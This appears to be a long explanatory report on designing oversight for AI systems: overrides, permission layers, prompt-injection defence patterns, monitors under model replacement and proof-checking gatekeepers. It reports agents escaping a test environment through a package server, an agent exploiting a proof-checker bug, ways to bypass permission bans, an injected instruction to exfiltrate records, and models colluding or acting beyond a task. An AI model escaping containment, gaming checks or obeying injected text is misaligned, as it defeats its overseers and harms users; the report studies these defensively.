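An override that can crash an aircraft should not depend on one sensor. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong when it matters, and the sensors fail independently. An override with one sensor has that same chance of acting wrongly. Requiring two sensors to agree lowers the chance to 1 in 100 million, but the override then fails to act when needed if either sensor is wrong, and the chance of that is about 1 in 5,000. That is a good trade for an override that pilots rarely need, but not for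 a car's emergency brakes. With three sensors and a majority vote, the chance of each kind of error is about 1 in 33 million.

After the Lion Air report, Boeing said that the redesigned MCAS would compare two sensors and act only if they agreed, according to World of Aviation. The redesign also stops MCAS from activating repeatedly on the same false reading and limits its force so that pilots can overcome it with the control column.

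An override also needs a condition for ending. In Phan and colleagues' rover, the backup returned control once the nearest obstacle was far enough away. The original MCAS stopped pushing the nose down after each activation, but it could start again on the same faulty sensor data and undo the pilots' corrections. At the airline, a fraud alarm could freeze refunds for 24 hours, and extending the freeze could require new evidence or a manager's decision. Otherwise, one false alarm could block refunds indefinitely.

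### Should a human always have the final say?

The 737 MAX crashes seem to support giving humans the final say. The Lion Air pilots were right to pull the nose up, even though they did not understand why it kept dropping. A person can notice that an automated override makes no sense in a situation its designers never considered.

The Uber crash, by contrast, suggests that giving a human the final say is not always enough. The operator had the final say, and investigators found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been watching the road. They described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber had done too little to prevent. The F-16 pilot who passed out could not have used a final say.

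The pilots of the 737 MAX also formally had the final say. They could stop MCAS by cutting power to the motor it used, and Boeing assumed in its safety case that they would react correctly. In both the Uber and Lion Air crashes, the design relied on a person who had the authority to correct the machine but lacked the attention or the information to do it in time.

A better rule is to decide who has the last word by how much time there is. A clerk has days to review a disputed refund, so the clerk should be able to overrule the checker. A driver with 1.2 seconds left should not have to approve emergency braking. When a machine has to act first, a person should be able to cancel the action with a single obvious control, and the machine should not resume it on the same evidence.

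If overrides are easy to cancel, a person can also cancel one that is right. One remedy is to make stopping easier than restarting, if stopping is safe. The airline could let any clerk freeze refunds but let only the duty manager lift the freeze.

### Who may change the rules?

The human with the last word may not be there when the system runs. People at Uber decided to turn off Volvo's emergency braking long before the car reached Tempe. In effect, they overruled the overseer in advance for every trip, without seeing the situations in which it would have acted.

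Such changes can also happen gradually. Joshi and colleagues describe financial companies that relaxed an agent's confirmation requirements step by step, until a cautious pilot project had the powers of a high-risk system. They quote one account in which "no one made the decision at all". Their own system records which version of the rules was in force for each decision, so investigators can later find out what the agent was allowed to do, but not whether loosening the rules was wise.

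Claude Code makes it harder to loosen rules than to tighten them. If a user downloads a project that contains its own permission rules, its bans apply immediately, but its permissions apply only after the user trusts the folder. An organisation can also set bans that users' own permission rules cannot override. However, on a personal machine without such central settings or a team login, an add-on called a mod can approve an action that a ban would have blocked, so installing a mod lets its author override the user's bans.

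The order of precedence can differ between two layers of the same product. According to the University of Vermont, a central ban on reading a file is absolute for Claude Code's own file tools. In the sandbox that restricts shell commands, a permission to read overrides a ban, so users can widen access. An administrator who tests the ban only with the file tools could wrongly conclude that no user can get round it.

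## What do boundaries between components protect, and what breaks when one is replaced?

Boundaries between components limit what each one can reveal or do. A component that never receives a secret cannot leak it, and one without tools cannot act, even when no overseer is watching. Boundaries also let engineers replace one component and keep the rest. However, an interface usually specifies only the format of what crosses it, so a new model can fit the interface and still fail at tasks the old one did well.

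### Limits that need no overseer

Weng and colleagues rank limits on a model by what it takes to break them. Instructions in a prompt are the weakest, and checks in code are stronger. The strongest is a "capability-bound" limit, which holds because the component lacks the means to break it. For example, the software may never offer the model a particular tool.

Suppose the airline's agent answers billing questions. A filter could scan its replies for card numbers, but it would miss a number that the model spelled out in words. If software instead removes card numbers from every record before the model reads it, the model has none to reveal. This boundary works only if the airline removes card numbers from everything the model can read, including old conversation notes.

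Documentation can also describe a boundary that the software doesn't enforce. Codewhale, a coding agent that Weng and colleagues examined, runs a model's reply as Python whenever the reply contains a certain kind of code block. Its documentation calls this feature "sandboxed", but the code runs without approval and without a sandbox to seal it off from the rest of the computer.

### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

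Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, build agents around such limits. Their principle is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They describe six patterns that follow it:

| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Acting outside a fixed list, or reading the results of actions | Steer a request to the wrong item on the list |
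| Plan-then-execute | Changing the planned actions after reading untrusted text | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Using tools while reading a document, or letting one document affect how the agent reads another | Get the attacker's own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | Giving tools to the model that reads untrusted text | Corrupt a value that the other model passes on unread |
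| Code-then-execute | Departing from a program written before the untrusted text arrives | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | Keeping the user's message in view while writing the reply | Influence the action chosen before the message is removed |

The dual LLM pattern, which comes from the programmer Simon Willison, needs the most machinery. Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent to send an itinerary to the address in an attached letter:

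1. A privileged model, which can send email but never sees the letter, asks for the address.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the letter and extracts the address.
3. Ordinary software stores the address under a label such as `$VAR$` and shows the privileged model only the label.
4. The privileged model writes a call that sends the itinerary to `$VAR$`, and the software fills in the address as the call runs.

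If the letter contains a hidden instruction to send out all passenger records, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot send anything. But the letter can still supply the attacker's address, and the system will send the itinerary there. The boundary protects only the choice of action, so the airline would need a separate rule limiting who can receive the itinerary.

These patterns also rule out some useful work. An agent cannot plan in advance for "do whatever this letter asks", because the plan depends on the letter. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they accept this limit and look for narrower agents that can. For a booking assistant they suggest the dual LLM or code-then-execute pattern, and for a customer service chatbot the action-selector or context-minimization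 pattern.

### Whole systems made of bounded parts

The Oxford researcher Eric Drexler proposes organising even very capable AI in this way. He describes AI as a set of services rather than a single agent with long-term goals, and later as an "open agency" in which models fill separate roles. A model in a planning role receives a goal as a prompt and writes a plan that others can inspect. Each task has a time limit and a budget. Drexler holds that one highly capable model could fill any or all of the roles.

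*Role Architectures*, another of his essays, argues that this makes alignment easier because engineers only have to ensure that a model behaves acceptably in one role, with designated inputs and a designated range of actions, rather than well in all possible circumstances.

One objection is that models in different roles might collude. For example, a reviewer might approve a planner's harmful plan. Drexler argues that designers could easily create conditions that make such collusion fragile. Even if he is right, models can fail together without colluding, because different models already share many errors. Using one model for every role would increase this overlap.

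Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a different division in 2022. His design plans by prediction. A learned world model, Pred, predicts the state that each action would lead to, a cost module, C, scores each state, and an "actor" searches for the actions with the lowest total:

total cost = C(s₀) + C(s₁) + … + C(s_T), where sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes two parts of the cost module. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, so training cannot change it. It covers immediate harms such as damage to the agent or a violation of hard-coded constraints on behaviour. The critic is a trained network that predicts the future intrinsic cost.

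The boundary here prevents training from changing the intrinsic cost, the part that defines what is bad, but the intrinsic cost still depends on components that are trained. If the world model wrongly predicts that an action is harmless, the intrinsic cost will score it as harmless. If the intrinsic cost reads the internal numbers of a perception network that is still learning, the meaning of those numbers can change while the formula stays the same.

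In slides for a talk, LeCun (2022) also describes how to train a faster network to copy the planner's choices, so that it can pick actions without searching for the lowest cost. The hard-wired constraints then affect the network's choices only through training, which does not guarantee that any single output will satisfy them.

The intrinsic cost also has to be right from the start. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* accepts that the design might lead to controllable AI, but only if somebody solves a hard technical problem centred on this module. An engineer can write a formula for a low battery much more easily than one for kindness.

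### Pressure to remove the boundaries

Designers may merge components to improve performance. *Beyond Monolithic Models* (2026) describes how end-to-end training adjusts every part of a system together to improve a single score. Each part can then adapt to the others' quirks, which often produces better results than training them separately. Training the parts together also makes them hard to separate again, because a new perception component gives the reasoning component different inputs from those it was trained on.

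Companies also have a commercial reason to keep components separate instead of using a single end-to-end network. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes a company platform where teams could test a new version of one component while leaving the others unchanged, which cut the time for an experiment from weeks to hours. NVIDIA's driving system combines the two approaches by pairing an end-to-end network with a classical stack.

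Another objection is that components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose one of the airline's models can read passenger records and another can send email, but neither can do both. Neither can leak the records alone, but if they share a notes file, the first can copy records into it and the second can email them out without either exceeding its permissions.

The best reply is to treat the notes file as a boundary too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do this for anything a quarantined model returns. In one version, software accepts the result only if it is a number, so it cannot contain an instruction or a passenger's name. This works when the next component needs only a number, but a summary of a complaint has to be prose, which can contain almost anything, including instructions and names.

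### What a component assumes and promises

Engineers can look for such gaps by writing a contract for each component, which states what it assumes about the rest of the system and what it guarantees in return. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, define a component M as meeting its contract if

behaviours of M ⊆ G ∪ Ā

where G is the set of behaviours that keep the guarantee and Ā is the set in which the assumption is false. In their example, an agent assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and guarantees that it will refund only up to the authorised amount. If the service authorises $300 and the agent refunds $400, the agent has broken its contract. If the service authorises $3,000 by mistake and the agent refunds that much, the assumption was false and the service is at fault.

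Components fit together safely if every assumption that one component relies on is guaranteed by another. In the notes example, the model that sends email relies on the notes containing nothing confidential, but no component guarantees this. Xiao and colleagues check individual contracts and look for conflicts between them, which they call a first step towards combining contracts for agents.

Contracts are harder to rely on when one of the components is a model. Ordinary code behaves the same way until someone edits it, so a guarantee that engineers have verified continues to hold. Weng and colleagues point out that a model's guarantee holds only where the surrounding program checks it. They studied 40 agent systems and found 496 places where the program calls a model. At 82 percent of these, the program made checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3 percent met every requirement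 that the task implied. They tried to exploit 60 of the weaknesses and succeeded with 38, and a small change to the code stopped all 38.

Meeting a contract also doesn't guarantee any behaviour that the contract leaves out. According to *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (2025), agents that satisfy the same contract are equivalent only with respect to that contract. If the airline's contract requires a well-formed cancellation call for one of the customer's own bookings, a model can satisfy it while cancelling the wrong one of those bookings. The airline may not notice that it was relying on the old model to choose the right booking until it installs a new one.

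### Tasks that fail after an update

Companies often have little choice about when to replace a model. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied code changes on GitHub that moved applications away from models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shut down. An estimated 82 percent of the changes came after the shutdown date, though some of those applications were no longer in active use. When the provider had given a year's notice, 13 percent came after the shutdown. A few applications failed silently. One that identified animal breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time because its code turned the retired model's error into a normal result.

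Some applications already had a software layer that hid the choice of model from the rest of the program. This layer made the repair smaller, but 70 percent of these applications still changed models after the shutdown. Updating the model name correctly was sometimes not enough, because some replacement models reject settings that the old ones accepted.

When the new model does run, its average score can hide what has changed. Researchers use the term negative flip for a task that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measure the rate as

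negative flip rate = P(new model wrong | old model right)

In a comparison of old and new versions of small open-weight models, the new versions failed some problems that the old ones had solved. Depending on the update, the old version solved 121 to 296 short programming exercises, and the new version failed 17 to 40 of those.

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single failure may be due to chance. To rule this out, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each, in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*. They counted a question as reliably worse only if its success rate showed a statistically significant fall of at least 20 percentage points. The average score on 300 instruction-following tasks rose by 1.9 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. About 34 of those tasks became reliably better, and 25 became reliably worse.

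The next update, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the score on the same tasks by 3.9 points. When Xu and Wu ignored small differences in formatting, the loss shrank to 0.04 points. A person reading the answers would hardly notice the change, but it would affect a program that expects an exact format.

An update can also improve a model's formatting while making its decisions worse. The data company Toloka found this when it tested agents on 711 simulated office workflows, five times each, for *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*. In airline tasks, GPT-5.5 often sent badly formatted requests to a customer service tool, and the GPT-5.6 models mostly avoided this. But average success across all the workflows fell from 65.7 percent with GPT-5.5 to 62.0 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol at the same reasoning setting.

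Toloka then looked for tasks that one model nearly always completed and the other nearly always failed. Across four comparisons, the new model did much worse on 123 of these tasks and much better on 30. In about a third of the 123, it did too much, for example by opening a second ticket after finishing the job. In one failed run, a model correctly worked out that a customer was owed $662, because $35 of the $697 charge was non-refundable, but then refunded the full $697. That refund call could have passed a format check despite the wrong amount.

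Toloka tested the two generations months apart and cannot rule out a hidden change in OpenAI's service. The result is also unusual, since all eleven other updates Toloka measured improved the average. It is good evidence that an update can make an agent worse at a particular job, but not that updates usually do.

Replacing a model is most likely to break requirements that the prompt doesn't state. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that performance on 5.9 percent of unstated requirements fell by more than 20 percent after a model update, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The later of two GPT-4o versions released in 2024 was 48 percent less likely than the earlier one to write answers that a reader could skim. An airline that likes how its agent behaves should therefore write down the behavior it wants to keep before changing the model.

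### The same rules on a different model

Written rules help, but they don't have the same effect on every model. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models the same rules, character description and memories of refusing to cut corners. They then pressured each model to break a rule. Gemma complied in 97.1 percent of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5 percent and GLM in 93.8 percent. Repeating the test on the same model changed its result by less than a percentage point.

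The character description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no clear effect on the other two models. The gaps between models are small, and the one between Gemma and DeepSeek is barely significant. An operator could not have found these differences by asking a new model whether it would follow the policy, because all three expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run.

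An agent's stored notes may not transfer well either. Kang, Hsu and colleagues cite *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026), which found that notes with fixed fields worked reliably with a new model. With notes condensed into ordinary prose, accuracy rose or fell by 9 to 13 points, depending on which model replaced which. The paper advises testing the new model on the old notes and keeping the original records so that engineers can rebuild the notes if needed.

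Earlier studies cited in *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) found that replacing a component with a better one can make the whole system worse. The effect of a replacement can be very large when each step depends on the one before. In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026), researchers replaced single skills, such as reaching or grasping, in simulated robots that perform several skills in sequence. Replacing the reaching skill had effects ranging from a 55-point gain to a 59-point loss in the success rate of the whole sequence.

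Engineers can screen a new component before switching to it. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested a screen on 42 candidate upgrades for robots. The screen accepted all 18 good upgrades and stopped 18 of the 24 faulty ones. It most reliably detected changed interfaces and wider permissions, which are visible in a component's description. The six faulty upgrades that got through were borderline cases, which the design leaves to later trial runs. The 1995 upgrade method similarly ran a new unit on live input before using its output.

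Sheng and Lu suggest keeping the old model and sending it the questions that the new one is likely to get wrong. They found no single warning sign that works for every task and update. The method also works only while the old model is available, so it suits open-weight models better than commercial ones that the provider will shut down.

### Which overseers survive a new model

An overseer is one of the parts that a new model can upset. How much work it then needs depends on what it reads:

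| Overseer | What carries over | What the new model requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on tool calls | The same verdict on the same call and facts | Tests of how often it blocks and how the model responds |
| Filter on tokens | The grammar | A new match between the grammar and the model's tokens |
| Separate guard classifier | The ability to read the output | A new threshold, set on the new model's outputs |
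| Probe on activations | Only the method | Retraining |

A rule on tool calls holds up best when the model is replaced, because it does not depend on how the model chose the call. Xiao and colleagues keep their library of contracts separate from any model for this reason. If the airline's gate calculates the refundable amount from the booking record, it will block a $697 refund when only $662 is due, whichever model wrote the call.

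Replacing the model can still change how a rule affects useful work. Kang and colleagues, who built PolicyGuard, ran the same ToolGuard code with three agent models on the airline tasks. With the guard, the share of tasks completed correctly in all four runs rose from 46 to 52 percent for GPT 5.4, but fell from 48 to 44 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 72 to 58 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. One reason is that Gemini was less reliable at trying again after a block. An airline that kept its guard but switched models could therefore see the guard's effect change from a gain to a loss.

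Replacing the model inside an overseer can weaken the overseer. PolicyGuard normally used GPT 5.4 to check an agent that also ran on GPT 5.4. Counting only tasks completed in all four runs, the agent's success rate was 58 percent with this checker, 52 percent with the smaller GPT 5.4-mini, and 46 percent with no checker. The smaller model halved the benefit and reduced cost by about 13 percent. With it, the agent handled 22 of the 24 forbidden requests correctly in every run, down from all 24, and completed 4 of the 26 permitted changes, down from 5. With only 50 tasks, part of the difference may be chance, but two extra failures on forbidden requests matter more to an airline than the small saving.

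A separate guard classifier can read any model's text, but its threshold suits the outputs that engineers tested it on. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 percent of the old model's harmless answers, but 3 percent of the new model's because the new model discusses risks more often. An airline whose chatbot gives 10,000 harmless answers a day would go from 100 false blocks to 300. The classifier can also miss more harmful answers if the new model words them differently. Engineers have to measure both kinds of error again and may have to change the threshold.

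A probe that reads a model's activations is the component most closely tied to that model. If the old model has 4,096 internal numbers at the point where the probe reads them and the new one has 5,120, the probe has too few weights to run. When Sheng and Lu compared the internal states of old and new models, the sizes matched in only three of their five main updates. Even when the sizes match, the probe may fail because training can change what each number represents. In Anthropic's guard against weapons advice, the first stage is a probe that decides which conversations a second classifier will see, so replacing the guarded model means retraining that stage.

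### What a shared connection standard settles

The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. It specifies how a supplier describes a tool and its inputs, how an application calls the tool, and how the tool returns results. The airline can connect a new booking tool without writing special software for each model. A common format also means that a gate has only one kind of message to inspect, provided the agent cannot act in other ways, such as by running its own programs.

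The standard does not determine whether a call is wise or permitted. For example, refunds of $697 and $662 are equally valid messages. The standard also cannot make models equally good at using the tools. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for research groups, reports adding a second model from the same family without changing the surrounding software, whereas a model from another family required changes. The paper concludes that switching families first tests whether the model and the software can still interpret each other's tool calls, and only then whether the model gives good answers.

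## Could a gatekeeper that demands proofs govern a highly capable AI?

A gatekeeper that demands proofs could govern a highly capable AI in tasks where engineers can model everything that matters for safety and define harm precisely. In principle, its guarantee still holds when a far more capable model replaces the original, as does the guarantee of a rule on tool calls. Nobody has shown how to build such a gatekeeper for an AI that is allowed to do anything.

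*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a gatekeeper with three parts: a world model, a safety specification that also sets how much risk is allowed, and a verifier. The verifier approves an action only if there is a proof that the action meets the specification according to the world model. Shields use the same components, but in this design an AI can do the hard work of finding the proof, and the verifier only has to check it.

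### One plan for a power grid

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) suggested balancing an electricity grid as one of the first uses for a gatekeeper. Suppose an AI plans the next hour for a small grid with seven gas units of 100 megawatts each, some wind turbines, and a battery that can supply 150 megawatts for the hour. The AI proposes to run six gas units and leave the seventh off.

The world model gives a range for anything hard to predict. Demand will be between 970 and 1,030 megawatts, and the wind will supply between 320 and 450. Each running gas unit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during the hour, independently of the others. The specification requires the chance of a power shortage to stay below one in a million.

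A proof has to cover the worst value in each range. Six gas units, wind at its weakest and the battery together supply 1,070 megawatts, which is enough. If one unit fails, the total drops to 970, which may not be enough. The chance of at least one failure among six units is about 6 in 10,000, or 600 times the limit. The AI cannot prove this plan safe, so the gatekeeper rejects it.

The AI then proposes to run the seventh unit as a reserve. Now any single failure still leaves 1,070 megawatts, and a shortage requires at least two failures. Seven units make 21 pairs, so

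risk ≤ 21 × (1/10,000)² = 0.00000021

or about 1 in 5 million. The AI attaches this calculation to the plan as a certificate, and a small program can check it without any information about how the AI found the plan. If the AI has no valid certificate when the hour begins, a backup takes over, such as the grid's existing planning software.

A grid also needs corrections within seconds, which leaves little time to prove each one safe. Engineers could instead prove in advance that a neural network controlling the grid will keep it stable. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 update of Dalrymple's plan, warns that a conventional proof of this may be out of reach and suggests training a second network to act as a certificate. This network would compute a number V for every state of the grid, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If

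V(next state) < V(current state)

everywhere except at the stable point, the grid keeps moving back towards stability. Finding a suitable V is hard, but checking one is much cheaper.

### Estimating harm instead of proving safety

Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has also proposed a gatekeeper that learns its world model from data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it a Scientist AI. Its training rewards good explanations of the data and never depends on how its answers affect the world. It also keeps no memory between questions. The researchers hope this will stop it developing goals of its own. To check another AI's action, it would estimate the probability that the action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

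The earlier paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out how cautious the estimate should be. Suppose three theories of how the grid works fit the data, with probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 percent. Under these theories, the chance that a plan causes a blackout is 0.1, 1 and 60 percent respectively. The weighted average is about 1.4 percent, so a gatekeeper that used the average with a 5 percent threshold would allow the plan. A cautious gatekeeper uses the highest estimate from any plausible theory, 60 percent, and blocks it.

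A number α determines which theories count as plausible. A theory counts if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every more probable theory. With α at 0.01, all three theories count. With α at 0.05, the third drops out and the gatekeeper allows the plan. The researchers prove that

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the plausible theories

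holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is less than δ times the probability the true theory had before any data came in. If that was one in a million, 95 percent confidence requires an α below 1 in 20 million. Some very far-fetched theories can then veto a plan.

The researchers tested the rule on a simple game in which an agent chose among ten options for up to 25 turns, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. Over 10,000 games, a very small α prevented most explosions but blocked almost every action, while an α near 1 blocked little and led to frequent explosions. Values in between did about as well as the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. These results give no clear reason to prefer the cautious rule, and the researchers list overcaution among their open problems.

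Bengio's gatekeeper could work where nobody can write a world model by hand, but it relies on a neural network having learned the right probabilities, which no small program can check. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that if an AI guardrail must be as intelligent as the AI it oversees, there is little reason to use the untrusted AI at all. Bengio and colleagues' best answer is that companies may deploy powerful agents anyway, and a guardrail would add a line of defence. A gatekeeper that checks proofs avoids the objection, because checking a proof takes far less intelligence than finding one.

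### What happened to the UK programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed Dalrymple's idea with £59 million. He hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers, by showing that an AI behind one could run something like a power grid better than existing methods do.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI for this work, and moved the money to tools for modelling and verification. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had exceeded his expectations, so many of the abilities he needed would probably arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA later dropped its planned funding call for physical applications such as grids because, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved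 the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

In May 2026 Nora Ammann, who had replaced Dalrymple as director, wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become "less likely". The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now aims to help AI produce verified software and infrastructure, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for proposals offered £20 million for three to six teams to build software with machine-checked proofs, and for a separate team to attack it. The work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks of building, one of attacks and one of review.

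The first projects were due to start in September 2026. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page that it will name the teams "in the coming months". The team on an earlier project, on medicine supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and is working with companies to test its tools. ARIA changed course before it had tested a gatekeeper on a grid, so its decision is not evidence that one would fail.

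### Can anyone model the world or define harm?

Critics object that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that engineers can allow for errors in the world model. If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, an action that is provably safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

In the grid's world model, gas units fail independently, but a frozen pipeline could stop several at once. If this happens in one hour out of 100,000, the formula gives a 92 percent chance of getting through a year of 8,760 hours without it. The 8 percent chance that it does happen is almost ten times the risk that the specification allows over a year. The allowance also helps only if someone has a good estimate of ε, and that estimate is unlikely to account for a pipeline that was overlooked.

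Their second reply is that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if this is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But a dangerous AI needs to find only one plan that works, whereas a gatekeeper's world model has to cover every way an approved plan could cause harm. The AI's own understanding may also be encoded in its weights in a form nobody can inspect.

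Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. A written world model at least lets regulators and outside experts see those assumptions and challenge them.

Harm is also hard to define. If the grid's specification requires enough power for all connected customers, the AI could meet it by disconnecting a town. Engineers would probably foresee that loophole, but a more capable AI can find less obvious ones. Harm is even harder to define for a chatbot, because whether its advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next.

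Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, reply that engineers can start with properties that are easy to define, particularly in cybersecurity. For example, they could prove that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues add that AI can help find gaps in a draft specification, and that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. Engineers can define a collision for a self-driving car even if they cannot define what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian. These are good reasons to begin, but engineers would still lack a definition of harm for an AI with no fixed task.

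### What cheap proofs change

The work required to produce proofs used to be one of the strongest objections to demanding them. According to ARIA, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. But in a 2025 test that ARIA cites, language models had to write programs that provably met 12,504 formal specifications. They succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean.

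AI went much further in 2026. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems and published 722 manuscripts in October, many with machine-checked proofs in Lean. After these results, it is hard to argue that proofs will always take too much work for complex systems. Tegmark and Omohundro note that people don't have to understand the proofs, only trust the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code.

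Even so, an AI will not find every proof it needs. The 722 manuscripts cover 372 groups of results, fewer than a tenth of the number of problems. In mathematics, a failed search wastes only computing time, but a gatekeeper has to refuse any plan that the AI cannot prove safe in time, even if the plan is safe. Kang and Kim show that better AI cannot remove this problem entirely, because any computable rule for giving up will sometimes stop the search when a proof exists. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) adds that no fixed verifier can certify every safe behaviour once behaviours become complex enough. Both results mean that a gatekeeper will block more safe plans, but not that it will approve more unsafe ones.

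A gatekeeper that demands proofs can still approve something unsafe if a proof rests on a false assumption. Kang and Kim name four such assumptions: the checker works correctly, the mathematical theory behind it is consistent, the definitions mean what people intended, and the world model matches the real system. In 2026, AI helped find several bugs in Lean's checker, and an OpenAI agent used one to prove a false statement. Lean's developers fixed the bugs, and engineers can guard against others by running a second, independent checker.

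A mismatch between a proof's assumptions and the real system is harder to catch. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents in an isolated environment that it had checked in advance. The agents escaped through a server that supplied software packages, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In that check, OpenAI had treated the server as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send requests elsewhere. Kang and Kim point out that a proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

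Such errors can do more harm when the AI is more capable. If the grid's world model overstates how much power the battery can supply, plans that rely heavily on the battery will look cheap and safe. An AI that searches thousands of plans for the cheapest one that can be proved safe will tend to pick one of these.

Nora Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. ARIA is therefore funding tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions. These tools will have to keep reviewers attentive, because people can approve a dangerous command after approving 50 routine ones, and they could accept a false assumption in the same way.

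### Would developers accept the delay?

Dalrymple's original plan addressed this objection with a simplified model from game theory. He estimated that rival developers could agree to keep powerful AI behind gatekeepers if the research took less than 15 years and AI behind gatekeepers provided more than 5 percent of the economic value of unrestricted AI. He thought people at the time generally expected 30 years and 3 percent, and hoped that a successful programme would change this to 13 years and 6 percent. All of these figures are assumptions.

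Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that gatekeepers would take less work over time. Once engineers have a good specification and world model for a grid, they can check each new AI against them with little extra work, whereas they would have to repeat a full set of safety tests. This would help a grid operator that already wants a gatekeeper, but it gives an AI company little reason to wait while its competitors don't. So far, events support the objection. AI advanced faster than Dalrymple expected, and ARIA no longer counts on an international agreement. A government could still require gatekeepers for critical infrastructure, much as aviation regulators require certification, without asking every AI developer to slow down.

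### Where the argument works now

The case for demanding proofs is strongest for software with a precise specification. According to ARIA, formally verified software running in real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, withstood intense attacks by testers in a US military research programme. Some tasks come with a specification. When an AI translates a program into another language, for example, the old program defines what the new one must do.

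Proofs can also cover the boundary around an agent. *Containment Verification* (2026) presents a machine-checked proof that an agent's boundary policy holds whatever action the AI chooses, provided that every outside effect passes through the boundary. An airline could use this method to prove that its agent never issues a travel voucher above $100, but not that the agent gives good advice. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that agents attach to each action a short certificate that a verifier can check without seeing all the private data behind the action. A bank's agent could then prove that a payment follows the rules without revealing the customer's records.

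Power grids are a plausible next step because they meet most of the conditions Dalrymple set for an early demonstration: scientists understand how they work, operators can measure them, small changes do not make them unpredictable, and existing methods provide a baseline. Engineers still have to show that a gatekeeper's world model covers enough of what can go wrong on a real grid.

For general use, the world model would also have to cover human behaviour, because an assistant that talks to millions of people affects the world through what they do with its answers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest accounting for everything people might do instead of predicting what they will do. But almost any useful answer could help somebody cause harm, so a gatekeeper that accounted for every reaction would block most useful answers. A less strict gatekeeper would need reliable probabilities for how people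 behave, and a definition of harm that the public accepts and a highly capable AI cannot exploit.
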